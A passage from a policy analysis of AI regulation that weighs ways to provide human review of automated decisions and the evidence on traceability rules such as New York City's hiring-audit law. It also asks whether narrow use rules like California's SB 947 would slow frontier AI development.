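*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful test for the last column. It calls a required approval a "gate", because nothing takes effect without it, and oversight a "switch", because the system keeps running unless someone intervenes. A statute that requires review of each decision before it takes effect needs a gate for every decision.

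But a gate is not enough. A manager who must sign off on a batch of 20,000 decisions before they take effect is a gate for all of them, even if she has read only 400. A court should not accept her signature as a review of the other 19,600. Baum and Laux themselves say that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to make the position meaningful.

### Reviewing only what matters most

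Sorting by stakes is the most attractive of the four responses, because it concentrates attention where a mistake would do the most damage. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026), who works for the technology consultancy DoiT International, proposes such a system for banks and other regulated companies whose agents write code. The system sorts tasks by regulatory importance, closeness to customers, whether the change can be undone and how sensitive the data is. If an agent is to change the threshold for approving credit, a person must approve the approach before the agent writes any code and give a second approval before the code goes live. Adding a field to an internal log needs no human approval.

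Kang estimates that this would preserve 84–97% of agents' speed. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model, not from measurements at a bank. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, already uses a simpler arrangement. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely but must ask before submitting a computing job, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

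Reviewing only irreversible actions could greatly reduce the workload. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions taken through its service for businesses as irreversible. At that rate, 20,000 actions would include 160 irreversible ones, which two reviewers could check in a day at six minutes each. But a reversible action can still be serious. For example, an employer can reverse the mistaken rejection of a job applicant, but probably won't if nobody notices the mistake.

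The sorting can also go wrong. Kang's system sends uncertain cases to the strictest level, but he acknowledges that it can still put a task in the wrong level when it is confident in incorrect information. A high-stakes task could then go unreviewed. An employer can partly guard against this by checking a sample of the cases labelled low-stakes.

A legislature or regulator can decide in advance which decisions need human review. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, and an employer can't decide that some dismissals are too minor to review. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, as Kang describes it, requires human participation or oversight when AI is used to approve credit, new accounts or transfers of money.

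### Sampling

Sampling works better than the other responses as volume grows, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the volume. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true error rate. This holds for both 10,000 and 10 million outputs, provided the reviewers recognise the errors they see. The employer can also give reviewers much more than six minutes for each sampled case.

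But sampling can miss rare mistakes. If one output in 1,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 400 has about a two-thirds chance of containing no such errors. Sampling also does little for most of the people the system has already wronged. Baum and Laux point out that periodic review after decisions take effect can change how the system makes later decisions, but it comes too late for the one just made. A company that samples 2% of its decisions may learn a lot about its software, but it has not complied with a duty to review each one.

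### Letting AI screen the outputs first

Anthropic's experiment supports the use of AI screening. The automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers themselves refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

Those figures don't include how often the check blocks safe commands. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, but doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistaken. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

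Peer review of scientific papers provides some evidence on what AI screening misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans, so adding a second or third AI reviewer brings fewer new points than adding people would. A panel of three AI reviewers identified 83% of the parts that humans had criticised, but only 46.3% of the specific criticisms.

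AI reviewers can still add to what human reviewers find. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. In a trial at the AAAI conference on AI, more than half of participants found the AI reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). However, 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed.

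If the AI screen clears a decision and no person examines it, the employer has not provided human review. Having a person examine every case using the AI's notes might satisfy the statute, but it would save much less time. Colorado's proposed rules appear to prohibit even this, since the reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review.

### Capping output

A cap is the only one of the four responses that fully satisfies a duty to review every decision, but it also has the most obvious drawback. If a lender with 125 reviewers receives 20,000 loan applications a day, half the applicants have to wait or go elsewhere, including many whom the software had assessed correctly. The problem is much smaller for dismissals, because even a large employer doesn't dismiss thousands of people a day.

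A cap also protects the quality of review only if the time per case stays fixed. The lender could double its cap by telling reviewers to spend three minutes on each application. SB 947, Colorado's law and the AI Act set no minimum time for a review. Colorado's requirement to consider the available relevant evidence makes very short reviews harder to defend, and its proposed record of review times would make them easier to find. Under SB 947, an employer could much more easily handle a growing workload by having reviewers sign off faster.

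Companies have more ways to save reviewer time when the law doesn't require review of each decision. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring only that overseers can really intervene, so for most high-risk uses a deployer could combine sorting, sampling and AI screening. They note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring review of each decision, but under its main exceptions review on request is enough. If 1% of the people affected by 20,000 decisions a day asked for a review, six-minute checks would take 20 hours a day instead of 2,000. Most companies of that size could afford this, and they would have time for much longer reviews.

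## What do logs, labels and other traceability rules achieve?

Traceability rules avoid the main problem with human review, because software can record 20,000 decisions a day almost as easily as 200. But somebody still has to find a recorded mistake and have the power to correct it. Experience with New York City's law on hiring software suggests that many companies will publish no records if they can decide whether the law covers them, and that officials can overlook obvious faults in the records that companies do publish.

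### How logs, labels and identifiers work

A log records what a system does as it runs. If a bank's software refuses a loan to a woman who earns $42,000 a year, a good log would contain the software's version number, the data it received, the score it produced, the bank's cut-off, the time and the name of anyone who reviewed the result. An investigator might then discover that the software received an income of $4,200 because someone had dropped a zero. The bank and its vendor can usually read the log and a regulator can often demand it, but the applicant may see only a summary.

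*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability, which means that outsiders can check a system against a standard, from explainability, which means that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. The investigator in this example needs only auditability, because she can find the missing zero without knowing how the model weighs income.

Logs usually fail because of simple record-keeping problems. If a bank's log omits the software's version number, an investigator can't rerun the same version to check an applicant's score. If the bank keeps scores in one database and reviewers' decisions in another, with no shared case number, she can't match them. The bank may also have deleted the log before the applicant complained. The AI Act generally allows deletion after six months.

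A label marks content as AI-made. China's rules on generative AI, as Verma and colleagues describe them, call for explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. A developer can also add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or words that detection software can find. If someone generates a picture of a flooded town hall, everyone can read a caption saying that AI made it. Anyone who opens the file's details might find the tool and the date in the metadata, but only people with the right detector can read the watermark.

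Ordinary copying removes many labels. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, cropping can cut off the caption, and heavy compression can weaken a watermark. People who run open-weight models can leave the label out altogether. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. If 30 of the 100 pictures on a website are AI-made and 60% of those still have a label, 12 of the 82 unlabelled pictures are AI-made. Anyone who treats an unlabelled picture as genuine will be wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 30% if there were no labels. Viewers also can't tell from a label whether a post is accurate. A real photograph of last year's flood can mislead people just as badly if someone posts it as today's.

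An agent identifier links an AI agent's actions to a person or company responsible for them, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. If a firm's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 50, the furniture shop could use an identifier attached to the order to find out which firm to call, and the firm could check its own records to see which employee started the agent. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, but that registration identifies the product and its developer, while the shop needs to know who was using the product.

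The identifier is useless if the agent logs in with an employee's password, because the shop's records will show an ordinary order from a person. Similar problems arise when a department shares one account or when an agent passes part of its task to another agent that has no identifier. A stolen identifier is worse than a missing one because it points to an innocent person.

### Evidence and learning

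The loan applicant can use the log as evidence only if she knows it exists and can get it. SB 947's notice partly solves the first problem for dismissed employees. The description of their data might reveal a wrong absence count, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the reviewer spent 20 seconds on the case. Records can also help the employer, since an employee who sees proof of a careful review may decide not to complain.

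Learning from incidents requires many comparable records, though not a complaint from any particular victim. For example, 40 missing zeros in a month suggest a badly designed form, even if each would look like a typing error on its own. Researchers could do the Allegheny County study only because they could still find out which scores the child-welfare workers had seen.

A company can learn from its own logs, but Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, so another bank may keep using the same bad form. Requiring companies to report serious incidents to a regulator would spread the lesson more widely than requiring them to keep logs.

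### When does a penalty deter?

A traceability rule can also prevent harm by making people expect to get caught. An employer who only weighs costs will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule.

SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation, so with a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of skipping a review is $50. If the review takes an hour and the reviewer's time costs $60, the employer saves $10 on average by breaking the law. Skipping the review costs more than doing it only if the chance of detection is above 12%. The employer may also gain more than the hour's pay, because a manager who wants to get rid of a worker has a reason to avoid a review that might clear the worker.

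But the employer also risks punitive damages, legal fees and perhaps a suit under the Private Attorneys General Act. If one detected violation in 20 costs an extra $20,000, the average cost of getting caught rises from $500 to $1,500. The expected cost of skipping the review is then $150, easily enough to make the review worthwhile.

Deterrence is also much stronger for large employers if one complaint can lead to an investigation of all their unreviewed dismissals. Suppose each unreviewed dismissal has a 1% chance of prompting such an investigation. An employer with one unreviewed dismissal faces an expected penalty of only $5. An employer with 100 has a 63% chance of at least one investigation, which would cost it $50,000, so its expected penalty is about $31,700, compared with the $6,000 it saved on reviewers. SB 947's rule on proof makes this scenario more realistic, since missing records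 would hurt the employer in all 100 cases.

California's legislators weakened SB 947's deterrent effect while revising it, because employers who break the law are now less likely to be held liable. According to the official digests of its successive versions, the bill originally let workers sue for damages themselves and required the Labor Commissioner to enforce it. The final law doesn't give workers that right to sue, and it allows the commissioner to enforce it but doesn't require this.

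Even a large penalty for skipping review may just lead reviewers to sign off quickly. A two-minute approval costs the employer $2 and leaves a record that looks like compliance. Penalties can deter this only if someone can prove that the review was a sham. The review records in Colorado's proposed rules would make that much easier than SB 947 does.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a useful test of whether companies produce the records that a law requires. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the results for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law doesn't require a log of each decision.

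The audits report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below 0.8 and still comply.

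In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and these 267 accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

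The missing audits don't prove that 95% of these employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants. Many may have decided that the law didn't cover them, since it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

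People who work with employers describe the same way around the law. The co-founder of an auditing firm, quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), said that many employers considered themselves exempt because their tool did not entirely replace human decision-making. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* considers employers outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Employers could make a similar argument about SB 947's phrase "primarily relies", so its notices may be rare too. California employers will at least have to prove their account if a case reaches court.

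A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement listing the tools it uses and the reason for any exemption it claims. Regulators would then have a list to check, and a false statement could itself be a violation. Labelling rules need a similar check, because a platform's count of labelled videos doesn't show that it complies unless someone also estimates how many AI-made videos have no label. One way to do this is to upload labelled test files and count how many labels viewers still see.

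### What the published audits left out

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing, so an employer's lawyer might reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

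*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024, of which 53% contain at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks less favourable to employers than the earlier figure, though the two conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain many ratios. It also shows that some employers published unfavourable results.

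The records were poor. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62% they could not identify the job concerned, though the law does not require audits to state it. Some employers or auditors posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier record. Without old audits and version numbers, nobody can tell whether a tool became fairer or the vendor replaced it.

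Missing data about applicants may matter even more, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some people the tool had assessed. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 40 of 150 women and the ratio falls to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio is 1.2. The true ratio could therefore be far from a reported 0.8, though both extremes are unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

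### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

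These figures suggest that *p* is very low. If a quarter of justified complaints arrive and officials then notice one violation in 17, about one justified complaint in 70 leads to a finding. The estimate is rough because applicants can complain in other ways and some of the 17 problems might not have been violations. At that rate, the expected penalty for a $1,500 violation is about $21. An employer that broke the law for months could in theory owe far more, but only if the city noticed.

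The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's own technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations could help a great deal, since an official who watches a recruiter use the software can see how heavily she relies on it. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

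New York City has a similar problem tracking its own agencies' use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which AI tools they use. The city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting it more honestly, and the city can't tell which from self-reports alone.

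The law changed some employers' behaviour despite this weak enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. So the law apparently deterred some cautious employers from using AI, but this reduced discrimination only if their recruiters were fairer than the software. The audits don't show whether they were, because the law doesn't require employers to measure bias in human decisions.

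### Compliance on paper

*Symbolic compliance* means following a procedure that looks like obedience but does little to achieve the law's purpose. Gerchick and colleagues collected some audits that are examples of this. Local Law 144 lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Applicants can't learn from such an audit how the tool treats them. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

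In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems. They found that companies have increasingly adopted guidelines, documentation and policies, but their staff often lack the training and support to use them well. They want regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff experience than of whether documentation reduces harm.

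Officials could make symbolic compliance harder by testing records instead of counting them. They could pick 20 logged decisions at random and ask the employer to reconstruct each one, including the data, the score and the reviewer's reasons. An employer with empty or unreadable logs would fail. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency in a standard format, and that the agency publish them in one place and keep the old ones. Keeping old audits would also stop employers from quietly replacing an embarrassing result.

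### Storage, privacy, trade secrets and design work

Logs of simple decisions are cheap to store. If a company makes 20,000 decisions a day and each log takes 50 kilobytes, three years of logs come to about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Logs of long agent tasks that include every document and screen the agent saw can be far larger. At 10 megabytes each, the same number of logs would take up about 219 terabytes.

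Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. A log that records why an employee was absent may reveal her illness, and keeping it for years gives thieves and curious colleagues more time to find it. SB 947 requires employers to anonymise other people's information in the descriptions they give to employees, but it doesn't cover the underlying files. Detailed records of how long each reviewer spends on each case also let employers monitor the reviewers. One compromise is to keep the main facts of a decision for as long as the person affected can sue over it, restrict who can read them and delete the bulky raw material sooner.

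Trade secrets cause trouble mainly because employers often don't own the hiring tools they use. Wright and colleagues point out that most employers lease these tools, and that employers and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or how the tool works. Vendors have a fair reason to keep this information from competitors, but a regulator could inspect it in confidence. A rejected applicant can also learn a lot from her own data and score without seeing the model.

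Developers have to do most of the design work, since an employer can't log a version number or an intermediate score that the software doesn't expose. Verma and colleagues list poor documentation and a lack of effective logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI. They attribute this partly to developers who work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional. Building a log into the product once takes much less work than having every customer improvise one, but it still takes engineers' time. A developer that already keeps detailed logs to fix its own bugs will have less to add.

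## Do the costs of use rules slow capability development?

The costs of narrow use rules such as SB 947 probably slow capability development very little, because these rules apply to a small part of what the largest AI developers sell. Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. The best studies of comparable regulation cover app makers, start-ups and ordinary French firms, which differ greatly from a company that spends billions of dollars on training models. Broader rules, or rules that make developers liable for what their customers do, could slow development much more.

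### Lost revenue

If a share *s* of a developer's income comes from the uses a rule covers, and the rule cuts that income by a proportion *d*, the developer's total income falls by *s* × *d*. For example, if covered uses bring in 10% of its income and the rule cuts that by 30%, the developer loses 3% of its total income.

Both inputs are illustrative. A *d* of 30% would be very high for a rule like SB 947, since an employer can keep its software and pay for an hour of a manager's time. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the GDPR, a much broader law, would eventually reduce total app usage, and therefore revenue, by 30.6%.

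There seems to be no public estimate of *s*. The nearest evidence is an index by the payments company Ramp, cited in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. In that index, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI model companies' revenue from business customers. So *s* depends mostly on what a few heavy users do with AI. If they mainly write software, *s* is tiny, because none of the five sets of rules requires anyone to review code. If they are banks and insurers that use AI to decide on loans and claims, *s* could be much larger. Either way, losing a few thousand small employers as customers would barely reduce developers' revenue.

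Other companies often stand between the employer and the AI developer, which makes *s* smaller still. Suppose an employer pays $100 for personnel software, and the vendor pays $10 of that to the developer whose model it uses. If the employer cancels, the developer loses $10. If the software only adds up timecards, it may not use a frontier model, in which case the developer loses nothing.

A 3% loss matters less to a company that is growing quickly. If *g* is the yearly growth rate of its income, the loss delays the company by

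−ln(1 − *s* × *d*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

This is the extra time the company needs to reach any given level of income. The table shows the result for three invented rules.

| Share of income covered (*s*) | Cut in that income (*d*) | Total loss | Delay if income doubles every year | Delay if income grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1 day | 4 days |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 16 days | 61 days |
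| 30% | 50% | 15% | 86 days | 325 days |

A rule on dismissals is probably closest to the top row. To reach the bottom row, a rule would have to cover something like the "material effect" decisions in Texas's HB 1709 and drive away half the customers who use AI for those decisions.

The 3% loss in the middle row would be $1.5 billion a year for a developer with an annual income of $50 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so the loss could equal the cost of a whole system. But the developer could cut its least promising research, spend less on marketing or raise more from investors instead of canceling its best project. If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of its income, selling the same fraction of its shares would also raise 3% less, so outside funding would leave the percentage loss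 unchanged.

The calculation is too optimistic if the loss compounds. Lower income could reduce research, which could weaken the product and lower sales again. If this cut a company's annual income growth from a factor of 2 to 1.94, its income would be 14% lower after five years. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compounding can make the opportunities lost to a regulation much more expensive than the compliance work.

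It is also unclear how closely frontier research follows demand. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, said it makes economic sense for developers to advance the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it. If Selland is right, a rule that slows adoption could slow research even at a developer with plenty of money. Mikhailov's point suggests a weaker link, since customers could stop buying older models without making the newest ones less useful, but neither of them offers a measurement.

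### Lost data

If people use a system less, its developer has fewer failed tasks and customer corrections to learn from. But a small drop in examples should matter very little. For example, when a developer estimates its system's failure rate, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so having 3% fewer cases makes it only about 1.5% larger. A developer with millions of examples would struggle to notice the difference.

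The loss of data would matter more if it removed nearly all the examples of one kind of task. If employers stopped letting software recommend dismissals, developers would learn less about judging absence records. Their systems might improve more slowly at that task, but the missing examples would have done little to improve coding or theorem proving. Developers may not receive this data anyway, because personnel files usually stay with the employer or its software vendor, and contracts or privacy law may prevent developers from training on them.

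A review rule could also create useful data. When a reviewer notes that a flagged absence was protected leave, she labels one of the system's mistakes. Some training methods already depend on this kind of work. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which requires many human judgements of a model's outputs to help train it. Under a review rule, deployers would pay for some of those judgements.

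But the judgements have to be good. The reviewer described earlier corrects 40% of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs. The table shows how many of her changes a developer could safely learn from if she reviewed 10,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Changes that fix an error | Changes that introduce one | Share of her changes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
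| 20% | 800 | 240 | 77% |
| 5% | 200 | 285 | 41% |
| 1% | 40 | 297 | 12% |

With the best system, seven out of eight of her changes are mistakes, so a developer that trained on all of them would make its software worse. Her changes are much more useful for training if she sees only the timecard software's flags, about half of which were wrong in the earlier example. She would then clear about 40 employees correctly and three incorrectly, so 93% of her changes would be right.

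Written reasons would help a developer tell good corrections from bad ones. Colorado's proposed rules would require them, but SB 947 doesn't, and neither requires the deployer to send the reasons to the developer. Review may therefore produce some good training data for specialised tools, but it is unlikely to speed up or slow general AI research.

### Design duties

A use rule is more likely to slow development if it requires changes to the model itself. The International Center for Law & Economics distinguishes the model, the trained mathematical core, from the system, the product built around it, including the interface, data pipelines and guardrails. Many review and traceability duties apply to the system. For example, a developer can add a stop button or an event log without retraining the model.

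If a developer assigned 50 of its 5,000 technical staff to build review and traceability features, that would be 1% of them. These numbers are invented, but the scale seems plausible. A study cited by O'Keefe and Frazier estimated that regulation-related tasks of all kinds take up 1.34% of the average American firm's spending on labour. The engineers who build logs may not be the people who invent training methods, and customers may want the logs even if no rule required them.

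Liability could push developers much further, for example under the fraud laws that the International Center for Law & Economics warns about. Under the joint-and-several liability in its example, a victim can collect the full damages from any one responsible party. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal $1 million and then goes bankrupt. If a court holds the developer jointly liable, the developer may have to pay the $1 million, even if it earned $20 from the fraudster's subscription.

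The developer can't respond by reviewing its own decisions more carefully, because the fraudster made the harmful decision. It has to monitor its customers, refuse more requests or train the model differently. The center therefore treats such a law as a rule on models, and it advises states to ask whether a proposed use rule effectively requires changes to the underlying model.

A developer that is liable for harmful use may still find it cheaper to filter a model's requests and outputs than to build a less capable model. The filter makes the public product less useful for some tasks, but researchers can keep improving the underlying model. Liability would slow capability development more if it made developers abandon a line of research or postpone training because they could not predict the damages.

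Rules on how a product is designed and built can be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in nuclear plants. Those requirements govern how companies build the plant, down to ordinary components. SB 947 places no comparable requirements on how developers build AI systems. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come somewhat closer, because developers must build and document a product to meet set requirements before they can sell it.

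### What the GDPR did to apps

The GDPR is a useful comparison because it has applied since 2018, gives people some rights over automated decisions (Article 22) and affects companies outside Europe. But it is much broader than a review rule because it also restricts how companies collect and use personal data, which many apps sell or use for advertising. Studies of the whole regulation therefore can't isolate the effect of Article 22.

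Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared then fell by 47.2%. The researchers also fitted a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They used it to estimate that the GDPR would reduce the value users get from apps by 32% in the long run.

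The missing apps included good ones. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Developers often can't tell before launch whether an app will succeed, so higher costs discourage future hits as well as failures. The same problem could affect experiments with AI, since a company that tries fewer uses may miss a valuable one.

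The size of these effects is uncertain. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the app developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Without them, it is hard to separate the GDPR's effects from those of other changes in the Play Store at the time. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers support the idea that the GDPR drove apps out, but they can't confirm the 47.2% figure, and the survey missed developers who had already left the business.

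The study's results don't transfer well to frontier AI developers. An app made by two people may earn less than a lawyer charges for a privacy review, so it makes sense for them to give up, but a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will pay for the review. Apps also got more than two-thirds of their revenue from advertising, which the GDPR directly affected, while a duty to check dismissals doesn't stop an AI company from charging for its model. The results are more relevant to small firms that build specialised products on frontier models. If those firms disappear, frontier developers lose some customers, but *d* already includes that lost revenue.

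### What the GDPR did to start-up funding

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in investment in European technology ventures with the change in the United States and the rest of the world over the same period. After the GDPR took effect, the number of deals and the amount raised in Europe fell relative to those elsewhere. The relative declines were largest for new companies, data-related companies and companies that sell to consumers. DCI, a research group that publicised an analysis by Jia and Wagman, reported that Europe had 26.1% fewer deals a month and that the average deal raised 33.8% less.

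A later paper by the same researchers, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examines where investors came from, using deals from 2014 to 2019. Compared with deals for American ventures, European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% in number and 13.15% in amount. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98% in number and 4.50% in amount, but neither fall was statistically significant. American investors also became about 37% more likely to join a deal alongside Europeans, which partly offset the decline. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and an organisation called Data Catalyst supported two of its authors.

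These studies suggest that regulation can discourage investors who don't know the local rules, but they don't show how much investment was lost worldwide. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 deals and the United States has 110, which puts Europe 18% behind, but the total is still 200. That is bad for Europe but doesn't necessarily slow AI research overall. Comparing the two regions can't distinguish this from a case in which some of the investment disappears.

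The studies also count thousands of small ventures, whereas AI investment is highly concentrated. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that mega-deals, the largest funding rounds, made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. If a rule left mega-deals alone but cut the amount raised in all other AI deals worldwide by 13.15%, total investment would fall by only about 3.6%. The rule would barely affect the biggest developers at first, but it might prevent a start-up from becoming their rival ten years later.

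Concentration also makes national figures easy to misread, because a single large deal could look like the success or failure of a law. In the same paper, IT infrastructure received 65.21% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of this came from one combination of investor and country. Among EU members, the share was 27.8%.

### French firms just below a threshold

The most precise evidence on regulation and innovation comes from French labour law. A French firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to estimate how such duties affect invention, measured by patents.

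The economists found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. A firm with 48 employees has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow past 50. To check that the drop was more than a coincidence, they studied how firms responded to growing demand in their export markets. This demand generally led firms to innovate more, but it had much less effect on firms just below the threshold.

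Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss occurred because firms above a certain size, including large ones, each innovated less.

This is fairly good evidence that a modest burden can reduce innovation, and that firms innovate less when they expect smaller markets, which supports the revenue argument. But the 5.7% figure should not be applied to frontier AI. The French rules cover everything a firm does once it has 50 employees, whereas SB 947 applies to employers of every size and so creates no threshold to avoid. Even under a threshold like the French one, an AI developer with thousands of staff would not cancel a new model to stay small.

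The French rules reduced incremental patents, with no comparable fall in radical ones. The researchers suggest that a firm willing to cross the threshold will attempt something big. If AI developers behaved the same way, use rules would reduce minor product improvements more than major advances in capability. The French rules also shifted innovation towards labour-saving technology, so regulation that makes employing people more expensive could even increase demand for AI.

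Other research on employment law is mixed. According to the literature review by Aghion and colleagues, one study of American states found that stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees invest more in new ideas when their employer can't easily threaten to fire them. Another study of the same state laws found lower productivity and employment. Both studies suggest that a large effect would require much stricter regulation of dismissals than SB 947 imposes.

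### Studies of AI laws

So far, few studies examine AI laws themselves. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff had higher stock returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper suggests that investors value experience with EU regulation because it helps companies handle the new rules.

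A rule can raise the value of experienced companies by making it harder for others to compete, so the result doesn't show that investors expected the AI Act to help AI as a whole. The study also measures reactions to a proposal that the EU later changed. Still, it suggests that investors don't always treat AI regulation as bad news for the companies most exposed to it.

There is even less evidence on model releases. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people refer to the Act on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Model pages mainly document the models, while hosted applications, called spaces, offer tools and resources related to the regulation. So the Act has produced some paperwork and compliance tools, but references to it don't show how many developers delayed a model or never released it.

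### Could rules increase adoption?

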